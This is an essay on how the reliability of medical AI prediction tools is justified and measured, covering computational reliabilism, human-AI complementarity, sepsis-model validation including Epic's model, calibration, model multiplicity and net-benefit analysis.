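Durán defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs across "an appropriate range of cases", a phrase from the philosopher William Alston. This definition requires a way to decide which range is appropriate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, cites Stefan Buijsman's argument that reliabilists need a method for determining the range over which they measure reliability. The failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which the article also describes, shows why. The rocket failed about 37 seconds after launch because a software module could not fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space. Engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it was reliable over the range of that rocket's flights, but Ariane 5 flew outside that range.

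Durán accepts that a tool may be reliable only locally, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the best judgement of local doctors. This agreement is an imperfect test, since the doctors may be mistaken. Some of IBM's claims for the tool were reportedly exaggerated, so its American record is not a firm benchmark either.

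In practice, a hospital can state the intended range before it tests a tool, and doctors can use the narrowest relevant class for which the hospital has enough cases. But which class that is depends on the hospital's records, so two hospitals with the same tool and identical patients could be justified in different beliefs. An externalist who wants justification to depend only on the process can't accept this, but someone who wants advice about what to rely on can, because people with different evidence often should believe different things.

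### How reliable is reliable enough

No single figure for the share of true beliefs can serve as the standard. A rule that never alerted anyone would be correct for 93% of the patients in the sepsis example, ten percentage points more than the actual tool, but it would be useless because it would miss every case of sepsis. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, regard the lack of a threshold as a major flaw in computational reliabilism. They require at least that true beliefs outnumber false ones, but they expect much higher rates in many uses, with separate limits for false positives and false negatives and attention to errors in different social groups.

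They argue that the required level should rise with the moral stakes, and they use a well-known pair of cases. You drive past your bank on a Friday, see long queues and go home because you remember that it opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would mean a small fine, we might say that you know the bank will be open, but if it would be disastrous, we might say that you don't know until you have checked the opening hours, even though your evidence is the same. Pragmatic encroachment is the view that practical or moral stakes can change whether a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge.

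Schmidt and Blatt think that if this view is right, higher stakes require the process to yield true beliefs at a higher rate and the person who vouches for it to give a more thorough justification.

Some philosophers reject pragmatic encroachment and hold that only evidence and truth bear on whether a belief is justified. They can still agree with most of the practical advice. On their view, serious consequences don't affect whether the doctor's belief is justified, but they do make it worth gathering more evidence before she acts. On either view, a tool that rules out fractures needs more testing than one that sorts appointment letters. The dispute matters even less if the doctor assigns a probability to the wrist being intact instead of simply believing that it is, because the decision rule can then account for the stakes. Neither side specifies how reliable a tool must be, so a hospital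 has to justify its own threshold.

### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys has argued that a model's reliability depends on the quality of its errors as well as their number. A face-recognition system might identify the right suspect almost every time but in a rare case name an innocent person. That error barely changes the success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be bad enough to make us stop calling the system reliable.

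Durán answers with several conditions for keeping or suspending that judgement. Users should run the algorithm again, since the same serious error in independent runs suggests a systematic fault rather than bad luck. If circumstances have changed, for example because people now wear masks, users should suspend their judgement until the old circumstances return or someone adapts the system. If a better indicator becomes available and undermines the one they were using, they should switch to it.

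Running the algorithm again on the same input is a weak test for many medical models, because they always give the same output and so repeat any mistake, whether it is part of a pattern or affects only one unusual X-ray.

Durán relies on scrutiny by the relevant community to catch errors that no existing indicator covers. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were under her name. Durán suggests that doctors check critical outputs like this one against the patient's history, but grants that checking every output would defeat the purpose of the tool. However, when a model misses a fracture, it outputs an ordinary "no fracture", and nothing about that output prompts a check.

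Durán also doubts that any epistemology could meet Humphreys's standard, and this reply is more convincing. Every experienced doctor has made at least one bad mistake. The harm an error does is mainly a reason for safeguards when people act on the output. Still, a bizarre error can be evidence about how the model works. If the fracture model reported a break in an X-ray of an empty table, the hospital would learn that the model does not work as everyone had assumed, and it should expect failures elsewhere.

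### The person and the tool together

Schmidt and Blatt's other main criticism is that Durán and Formanek apply the word "reliable" to the computation, although the theory is about justified beliefs. A person forms those beliefs after reading and interpreting the output.

Schmidt and Blatt illustrate this with KIARA, a project that develops a robot for investigating radiation hazards in places such as suspected bomb laboratories. If the screen labels an object "door, 100%", an inexperienced police officer could easily conclude that the object is certainly a door. Someone who knows the system's limits would treat the figure as a confidence score and be more cautious. Both see the same output, but perhaps only the second person is forming beliefs in a reliable way.

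The developers designed the robot's radiation map to detect radiation from solid objects, so it too may mislead an officer in a contaminated laboratory where the source is not solid. Gamma rays can also overlay alpha or beta rays that the map does not show. The officer needs to understand these limits and to have practised deciding when to distrust the map.

Testing the fracture model alone shows how often its reports are right. It does not show how often emergency doctors form correct beliefs after reading them, and that rate may differ for junior doctors and radiologists. Durán now accepts that the process includes both the algorithm and the setting in which people design, use and maintain it. Schmidt and Blatt agree that the reliability of user and computer together depends largely on how often the computer is correct.

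### Complementarity as an indicator

In January 2026, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, made the pair itself the object of the theory. They ask when a third party, such as a patient, is justified in believing a prediction that a doctor makes with an AI system's help. Their answer is that the interaction between doctor and system must be reliable for that task. As one indicator of this, they propose complementarity, which a team achieves on a set of cases when its error is lower than the doctor's alone and the model's alone:

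*L*(team) < min{*L*(doctor), *L*(model)}

Here *L* is a measure of error, such as the number of X-rays misread. Suppose a doctor and the fracture model each read X-rays of the same 1,000 adult wrists. Working alone, the doctor misreads 100 and the model misreads 80, including 30 that both misread. They therefore disagree about 120 wrists, of which the doctor misread 70 and the model 50. If the doctor always defers to the model, the team makes 80 errors. If she settles 90 of the 120 disagreements correctly, the team makes 60 errors and achieves complementarity.

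Ferrario and colleagues count past complementarity as an indicator of technical performance. Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. Nobody can improve on a model that makes no errors, and a poor doctor and a poor model can do slightly better together than either does alone and still do poorly. A good overall result can also hide failures in particular groups of patients.

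They also weigh the improvement against the time and other resources it takes. Let Δ be the reduction in error compared with the better of the two working alone, *c* the resources the collaboration uses, and λ the reduction in error an institution demands per unit of resources. The net gain is Δ − λ*c*. The team above avoids 20 errors. If the doctor spends five minutes on each disagreement, the reviews take ten hours, and a hospital that demands one avoided error per hour has a net gain of ten avoided errors. In another of their examples, a forensic examiner and a voice-comparison tool nearly always agree, so the team can be highly reliable with very little complementarity, and further discussion would mostly delay the courts.

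The evidence suggests that complementarity is hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI teams often beat humans alone but on average did not beat whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. In prediction tasks, the teams did worse than that on average, by a statistically significant margin. Showing people explanations or confidence scores did not dependably help. Complementarity will therefore seldom be available as evidence for a diagnostic tool. If reliability belongs to the doctor and the model together, adding a doctor to a good model may lower it.

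### Reasons to think a tool reliable

Schmidt and Blatt describe computational reliabilism as a hybrid of externalism and internalism. They think guidance for action has to rest on people's reasons for thinking a tool is reliable.

The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, collects such sparse data about black holes that many different images would fit, so algorithms have to fill the gaps. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that even here scientists can establish that an opaque algorithm is reliable without explaining how it works, provided that other methods independently check the results. A CT scan provides such a check on the fracture model, but a model that predicts recovery after cardiac arrest has no equivalent for patients whom doctors have taken off life support.

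Few doctors, and almost no patients, could assess such checks. Schmidt and Blatt therefore assign the work to certifiers, institutions that assess tools against recognised standards and are overseen by expert groups. Certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts and how they interact, the crucial design choices, the problems the developers foresee in particular uses, and what they have done about them. Certifiers may also need something like clinical trials. They should examine how people work with the tool and certify the training that teaches users its limits. The officer with the robot, the officer's commander and the public could all rely on the certifiers' testimony.

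One objection is that relying on certification only moves the question from the tool to the certifier. Schmidt and Blatt reply that trust in certifiers is usually reasonable in liberal democracies, because they protect free speech and public criticism can expose misconduct. This reply doesn't end the chain of reasons that Durán and Formanek left open, but it gives an ordinary user a sensible point at which to stop asking for further reasons.

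In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen doubts that accounts such as Durán and Formanek's fit the controlled networks of trust that scientific knowledge depends on. Certification supplies part of such a network by giving users an institution that can answer for the tool. It still leaves a gap, because a certifier of an opaque model can vouch only for how its makers built it and how it performed in tests, whereas a scientist can vouch for the steps of her own work.

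### Whether the indicators require transparency after all

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) raises three problems for the theory. The first is how warrant passes to a result and what justifies crediting a process with reliability. The second is whether an account of reliability can leave out a tool's internal features. The third is opacity about errors. The second problem threatens the theory's main attraction, which is its promise of justified belief without examining the tool's internal features.

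Several of Durán's own indicators support Alvarado. Verifying a program against its mathematics requires access to the program, and the choice of architecture and the treatment of errors are also internal features. Another indicator, whether the developers correctly built medical concepts into the algorithm, is hard to judge for a network that learned from pixels, because nobody wrote a definition of a fracture into it. Evaluators can check the label, the data and the test results instead. Ferrario and colleagues rely on much the same evidence when they apply this type of indicator to human-AI teams.

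Knowing how a model works internally can also help people find its errors. In a well-known example, a classifier that sorted pictures of huskies and wolves relied on snow in the background. If every wolf in the test pictures stood in snow and no husky did, the classifier would get a perfect score, but it would still call a husky in snow a wolf. A person who relied on it would therefore fail the condition for knowledge that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sensitivity, which requires that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. Someone who knew that the classifier used the snow would know to test it on huskies in snow and wolves without snow.

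Ferrario and colleagues reply that access to internal features is one of many contributors to reliability, and often optional. They count on monitoring, rules for passing difficult cases to a reviewer, and control of updates to catch failures. Schmidt and Blatt concede more. They want certifiers to have the construction model, a list of parts, design choices and foreseen problems, because, in Alvarado's words, it gives an idea "of the sources and the nature of possible errors". They are right, since monitoring often finds an error only after it has affected a patient. But the construction model is far less than a survey of the computation, and a doctor can do without it if someone has taught her the limits it reveals.

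Alvarado also objects to treating accurate detection as a replacement for expertise. The University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms* reports the argument that pigeons can quickly learn to detect cancerous masses on X-rays, but that this does not justify getting rid of radiologists. A reliabilist can agree, while holding that a flock's verdict would be a ground for believing that a mass was cancerous if tests showed that the flock was right often enough. But a radiologist can also notice a broken rib that the birds were not trained to find, and discuss with a colleague what the mass might be.

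### What reliability can justify, and for whom

The doctor at the start of this section saw a normal wrist where the model reported a fracture. The model reads 92% of adult wrists correctly, but she should be less than 92% sure that this one is broken, because she and the model disagree. In the example of 1,000 wrists, the model was right about 70 of the 120 on which they disagreed, or 58%. That rate might differ when the model is the one that sees a fracture, as it is here. A probability near 58% is high enough to justify a CT scan, but it is a poor reason to operate.

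A hospital deciding whether to buy the model has to consider all its patients, so the 92% matters more to it, as do the error rates of its doctors with and without the model. A certifier can be justified in believing such figures because it has examined the tests, but only for the model version and the kinds of patient and user that the tests covered.

The patient usually has none of these figures. She can still be justified in believing that her wrist is broken if she has good reason to trust the doctor and the institutions that checked the model. But her justification is only as strong as the similarity between her case and the cases they checked. If the model was certified for use by radiologists, but a junior doctor used it to read her X-ray at three in the morning, the certification gives her much less reason to believe the result.

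## How reliability is measured and where the measurements fail

To find out how often a model is right, someone has to compare its outputs with what happened to the patients. There are several ways to do this, and they can give very different impressions of the same tool. Four common measures compare the numbers of true positives (TP, correct alerts), false positives (FP, false alarms), false negatives (FN, missed cases) and true negatives (TN, everyone else). For the hypothetical hospital's sepsis tool, they come out as follows:

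| Measure | Formula | Sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert | TP / (TP + FN) | 420 / 700 = 60% |
| Specificity: the share of other patients who trigger none | TN / (TN + FP) | 7,905 / 9,300 = 85% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): the share of alerts that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 420 / 1,815 = 23% |
| Negative predictive value: the share of patients without an alert who stay free of sepsis | TN / (TN + FN) | 7,905 / 8,185 = 97% |

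Sensitivity and specificity start from the patient's outcome, which nobody knows when the alert sounds. The nurse knows only that there was an alert, so she needs the PPV, and that depends on how common sepsis is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a second hospital uses the tool with the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 2% of its patients develop sepsis. Of 10,000 patients admitted, 200 develop sepsis, and the tool catches 120 of them. It also raises false alarms for 1,470 (15%) of the other 9,800. Only 120 of the 1,590 alerts are correct, or about 7.5%, compared with 23% at the first hospital. An alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by four (60% divided by 15%) at both hospitals, but the odds before an alert are much lower at the second.

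Sensitivity and specificity also vary with the mix of patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a commercial sepsis model at four American health systems, choosing a threshold at each that caught 60% of cases. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the encounters they analysed involved sepsis, and 13% of alerts were correct. At MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, only 1.8% involved sepsis. With Michigan's specificity of 83%, about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct, but 20% were, because specificity there was 96%. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital, and more of MetroHealth's cases appeared in the emergency department. Most visits there also lasted only a few hours, which left less time for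 false alarms. A hospital that puts another hospital's sensitivity and specificity into the prevalence formula can therefore get the wrong answer, even though the formula is correct.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risks

Lowering the alert threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms, so a model's sensitivity and specificity apply only at one threshold. The AUC, which clinical papers often call the c-statistic, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

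The AUC measures discrimination, which concerns only the order of the scores. If a programming error halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, although a patient with a 14% risk would now appear to have a 7% risk. Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A model is calibrated if, for every value *p*,

*P*(outcome | predicted risk = *p*) = *p*

The nurse's belief that her patient's risk is about 14% and the hospital's choice of threshold both depend on calibration. If the tool reports twice the true risk for every patient, a 10% threshold triggers alerts starting at a true risk of 5%. Among patients right at the threshold, the hospital then gets nineteen false alarms for each extra case detected, instead of the nine it agreed to.

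*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model's discrimination can hold up while its calibration fails. EuroSCORE predicts whether patients will die in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Surgeons could still have used EuroSCORE to rank their patients by risk, but anyone using it to decide whether to have an operation would have seen a risk that was, on average, nearly three times the actual rate.

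### Testing a model at home and elsewhere

The usual test, on records kept out of training, is a form of internal validation because the patients come from the same population as the training data. External validation uses a new set of patients, either from the same place at a later time or from somewhere else.

A model can pass an internal test by relying on a shortcut, such as telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures. Van Calster and colleagues cite a network trained on 17,587 X-rays to detect hip fractures. On X-rays kept out of training, its AUC was 0.78. When the researchers compared broken hips only with intact hips from patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. The network had apparently learned much more about who gets an urgent X-ray and on which machine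 than about fractures. The original test could not reveal this because a random split puts images from the same scanners in both the training and test sets.

A model that uses no shortcut can still do worse in a new hospital, where patients differ and staff measure and record things differently. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues) applied sepsis models trained on American intensive-care records to 40,132 admissions in Berlin. The AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Part of the fall may come from the sepsis label, because the Berlin records had no microbiology results and the researchers had to infer suspected infection from antibiotic treatment alone.

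*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found that models for intensive care lost 0.037 of AUC on average at new hospitals, and more than 0.05 in about half of the studies. A lower AUC doesn't always mean that a model has got worse, because patients who closely resemble one another are harder for any model to rank. Van Calster and colleagues discuss 104 models of cardiovascular disease whose median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 in outside data. About a third of that fall disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences in the patients.

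Most published models are never externally validated. Rockenschaub and colleagues found external validation in only 84 of 572 studies (14.7%), though the share was rising. Of those 84 studies, 70 used one or both of two well-known American datasets, so validation often shows only that a model works on the same records as competing models. In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) searched titles and abstracts across clinical prediction research and found that the share describing an external validation rose from 3.0% in 2001 to 13.9% in 2025. The true share may be higher, because a keyword search misses validations that appear only in the full text.

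In reviews of single fields, rates of external validation range from about 12% to 46%, and some of the validations are weak. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, a 2025 review of models for use after diabetes in pregnancy, reports that 12 of 103 models had been externally validated, only three of them in an independent sample and none by independent researchers. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* (2026) reports seven external validations among 40 studies, five of which used later patients from the same institution. The highest rate, 46%, comes from *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* (2026), but a few models account for most of the testing there, and one has had 16 external validations in ten countries.

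Measured performance may also depend on who does the testing. *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* (2026) describes a model with an AUC of 0.85 in its developers' internal test and 0.80 in their external test. When another team tested it at centres in several countries, the AUC was 0.63.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation in 2021. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

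The Michigan researchers examined 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 7% involved sepsis, and found that the model had an AUC of 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations, the same share as the hypothetical tool, but caught only 33% of sepsis cases, compared with the hypothetical tool's 60%. About 12% of its alerts were correct. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly.

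One of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from IHPI, a University of Michigan institute. The company and the researchers used different labels, so their figures measured success at different tasks.

#### Predictions made after doctors had acted

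Another problem was data leakage, which occurs when a test gives a model information that would be unavailable in real use or would make its prediction pointless. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who prescribed antibiotics for suspected sepsis could raise the patient's score and trigger an alert about the sepsis she already suspected.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs that staff had recognised possible sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They then scored each patient by the model's highest prediction up to three different moments:

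| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance, but this scoring method probably understates the model's performance. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours after admission, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had many more chances to receive one high score. The 0.87 is biased in the opposite direction, because the median total stay for patients with sepsis was 268 hours. Sensitivity doesn't depend on comparing the two groups, and the model flagged only one sepsis patient in five before the staff acted.

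A prediction made before the patient meets the formal criteria may also come too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis that many models use as a label. A doctor may therefore learn nothing new from an alert that comes five hours before the patient meets that definition.

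#### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, and by August 2025 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions in 227,091 encounters. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

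This is good evidence that the new version depends much less on what doctors have already done. It is weaker evidence about patients whom doctors overlook, because the study's definition of sepsis required an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated was counted as not having it. The alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted some of the orders that counted towards a diagnosis, though the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version was introduced. The figures also exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count by then.

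Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version at three Boston-area hospitals while it ran silently, so its scores could not influence anyone. When they scored each hospitalisation by its highest relevant prediction, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a prediction within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, cut the AUC to 0.53 because early false alerts silenced later ones that would have been correct.

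We can't discount every per-patient figure by the same amount. After Wong and colleagues tuned the model to each site, its AUCs for individual predictions, with a 12-hour limit, were still 0.75 to 0.85. In Berlin, Do and colleagues got similar AUCs whether they scored each patient's highest prediction or every prediction. Which figure to use depends on the decision. A hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch can use the figures for whole hospitalisations, but a nurse deciding whether to leave another patient to answer an alert needs the figures for individual predictions.

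### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose a hospital has dealt with all of these problems and has a well-calibrated model. Another model could be just as good and still give the nurse's patient a very different risk. Imagine a ward with equal numbers of four kinds of patient, whose risks of sepsis are as follows:

| | Fever | No fever |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 10% |
| Young | 10% | 2% |

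One model uses only age and predicts 20% for old patients and 6% for young ones. A second uses only fever and predicts 20% for patients with a fever and 6% for those without. Both are perfectly calibrated and have the same AUC. But an old patient without a fever gets 20% from the first model and 6% from the second, so only the first raises an alert under the 10% rule. A model that used both facts would give 10%, and adding a blood test could change the figure again. This is the reference-class problem, which calibration does not solve. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, conclude that truly individual risks do not exist, because a patient belongs to indefinitely many groups.

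Models can disagree even when they use the same facts about each patient. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, built a model of 30-day mortality from the records of 500 heart-attack patients. To imitate recruiting different people, they drew repeated random samples from those records, with replacement, and rebuilt the model from each one. The AUC hardly moved, with 95% of values between 0.77 and 0.82, but the predicted risk for a patient originally given 20% ranged from about 0 to 80%. With all 40,830 patients in the dataset, that range shrank to between 15% and 25%.

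More data helps with this kind of uncertainty, but there are others. Barreñada and colleagues trained models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They varied the type of model, the handling of missing data, the definitions of measurements and the hospital that supplied the patients. This gave 594 combinations, and they trained each on 100 random samples, for 59,400 models in all. They then applied every model to the same 100 patients:

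| | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread of one patient's risk, same method throughout | 22 points | 4 points |
| Models that disagree with the majority about surgery, same method | 6% | 1% |
| Models that disagree with the majority about surgery, all methods | 12% | 11% |

The spread is the range, in percentage points, that contains the middle 95% of estimates. With all methods included, it still averaged 39 points at the larger sample size, and for one patient it was 99. The average AUC was 0.92 to 0.93 throughout. Some of these models came from hospitals in other countries, so they would not all suit the test patients equally well. But a hospital that buys a model gets only one of them, and that model's validation figures don't show what the others would have predicted.

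An image model's predictions can depend even on the random numbers used to start its training. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on medical images, in batches of 50 networks that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, only two of the networks were statistically distinguishable from the best in their batch. The share of images on which the networks in a batch did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound.

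An image counts toward the 50% if even one of the 50 networks disagrees with the rest, so two networks chosen at random would disagree on far fewer images. Failing to detect a difference between two models doesn't show that they are equally good. Some of the breast-ultrasound networks differed in measured accuracy by as much as 16 percentage points, but the test set was too small to tell whether the difference was real.

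Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several networks and sending cases to an expert when the networks disagree. This identifies unstable predictions, but not images that every network gets wrong in the same way.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that similarly accurate models of reoffending agreed about individuals far more often than in the theoretical worst case. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. This resolves disagreements between models in the prisoner's favour, but the same policy would be dangerous for sepsis, where an estimate that is too low may harm the patient.

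#### Whether to report the uncertainty

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers provide an uncertainty interval with each risk estimate. One heart-attack patient in its examples had an estimated risk of 24%, with an interval from 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% would not know how little evidence supported it. Taking account of uncertainty can also change the estimate. In another example, a man wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The model's equation gives 5.1%, but the average over the plausible versions of the model is 4.7%, which is below his threshold.

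They do not recommend telling every patient about the interval. A single probability is already hard to explain, and adding an interval may cause anxiety without changing what anyone does. But a patient group member they consulted called it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients that predictions are uncertain. A reasonable compromise is to give doctors the interval and let patients choose how much they want to hear.

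Such an interval usually reflects only the uncertainty from which patients happened to be in the training data. The ovarian-cancer models show that other sources of uncertainty can be much larger, so a narrow interval from a big dataset may be falsely reassuring. Barreñada and colleagues nevertheless think a hospital can justify using a model whose individual estimates are this uncertain, provided that decisions based on it benefit patients as a whole. That justifies the hospital's policy, but it gives the nurse no reason to treat 14% as a settled fact about her patient, and she should use any other information she has about that patient.

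### What a validation study supports

Van Calster and colleagues argue against calling any prediction model "validated". A model's performance depends on who the patients are and on how staff measure the predictors and the outcome, all of which differ between hospitals and change over time. A single external validation therefore measures performance only in one setting at one time. They also criticise journals that require an external validation for every new model, because researchers may respond by reporting one favourable result.

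If "validated" meant only "well tested for this use", some models could be called validated. We call some drugs effective even though no amount of testing guarantees how they will work in future patients, and Van Calster and colleagues themselves say that consistently good results from tens of varied locations would be "important and reassuring". But *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) warns that the term is ill defined and that people may wrongly take it as a sign of approval for clinical use.

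A good validation study supports a narrower claim. Between October 2023 and October 2024, a version of the Epic model tuned to MetroHealth caught 60% of the hospital's eligible sepsis cases, by a stated definition, at a threshold score of 35. About 20% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Applying these figures to another hospital, or to MetroHealth in 2027, requires a further reason to think that the patients, measurements and working practices are similar enough. At Michigan, for example, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14.

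The study's margin of error does not cover this extra step. The 95% confidence interval for MetroHealth's 20% runs from 19% to 21%, but it accounts only for chance in which patients arrived. Estimating how much performance varies between places requires data from many places. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of COVID-19 deaths tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but in a new group the number could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 189. A hospital that used only the average to correct the model might make its predictions worse.

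Alpers and Westphal want researchers to state exactly how a study's conditions differ from those of the intended use. This difference, known as the validation gap, can involve the patients, the clinical setting or technical matters such as missing data. Of 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to report an external validation, only 50 specified what kind of transfer they were testing, and 17 discussed external validation only as future work.

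A hospital can close the gap most reliably by testing the model on its own patients before using it and continuing to check it afterwards. A common rule of thumb is that the test should include at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. The hypothetical hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis would reach 100 cases after about 1,430 admissions, but the one where 2% do would need 5,000. A small hospital could take years to collect that many, and by then its patients or laboratory equipment may have changed.

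## From accurate predictions to better decisions

A hospital that has tested its sepsis tool on its own patients knows how often the alerts are correct, but not whether the alerts do more good than harm. That depends on what staff do after an alert, how well it works, and how much harm missed cases and false alarms cause. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) observes that work on medical AI still concentrates on predictive performance, although hospitals have adopted few of the resulting tools and researchers rarely test them prospectively in clinics.

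### The threshold and net benefit

Let *B* again be the good that an alert does a patient who will develop sepsis, and *H* the harm that it does a patient who will not. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes the decision threshold as the risk at which acting and not acting have the same expected utility. At that risk, *t*,

*t* × *B* = (1 − *t*) × *H*, so *H* / *B* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

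The hospital's 10% threshold implies that a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms. If a missed case were only as bad as three, the threshold would be 25%.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests that doctors find their threshold by asking what is the most procedures they would do to find one case. A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%. A patient with young children might want a lower threshold, and an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures might want a higher one.

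Once a hospital has a threshold, it can subtract the harm of false alarms from the good of caught cases. The result is the net benefit. With *n* patients,

Net benefit = TP / *n* − (FP / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The unit is caught cases per patient. For the sepsis tool, with its alerts at a predicted risk of 10%, the results per 10,000 admissions are as follows:

| | A missed case is as bad as nine false alarms | A missed case is as bad as three false alarms |
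|---|---|---|
| Use the tool's alerts | 420 − 1,395/9 = 265 | 420 − 1,395/3 = −45 |
| Alert on everyone | 700 − 9,300/9 = −333 | 700 − 9,300/3 = −2,400 |
| Alert on no one | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, the tool is as useful as one that caught 265 cases with no false alarms, but in the second column, the same alerts about the same patients are worse than having no alerts.

Hoessly (2026) gives a simple explanation in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*. Using the alerts is better than having no alerts exactly when the share of correct alerts is above the threshold that the hospital's values imply. Here 23% of alerts are correct, so using them is better than having none at a threshold of 10% but not at 25%. Using the alerts is better than alerting on everyone when the rate of sepsis among patients without an alert is below the threshold. Here that rate is only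 about 3%, which is below both thresholds.

The second hospital is using the wrong decision rule, so the −45 doesn't show that it should reject the model. If it raised the alert threshold to 25% and the model were well calibrated, more than a quarter of the remaining alerts would be correct and the net benefit would be positive. If the model overestimated risks, however, low-risk patients would also cross the new threshold and could bring the share of correct alerts back below 25%.

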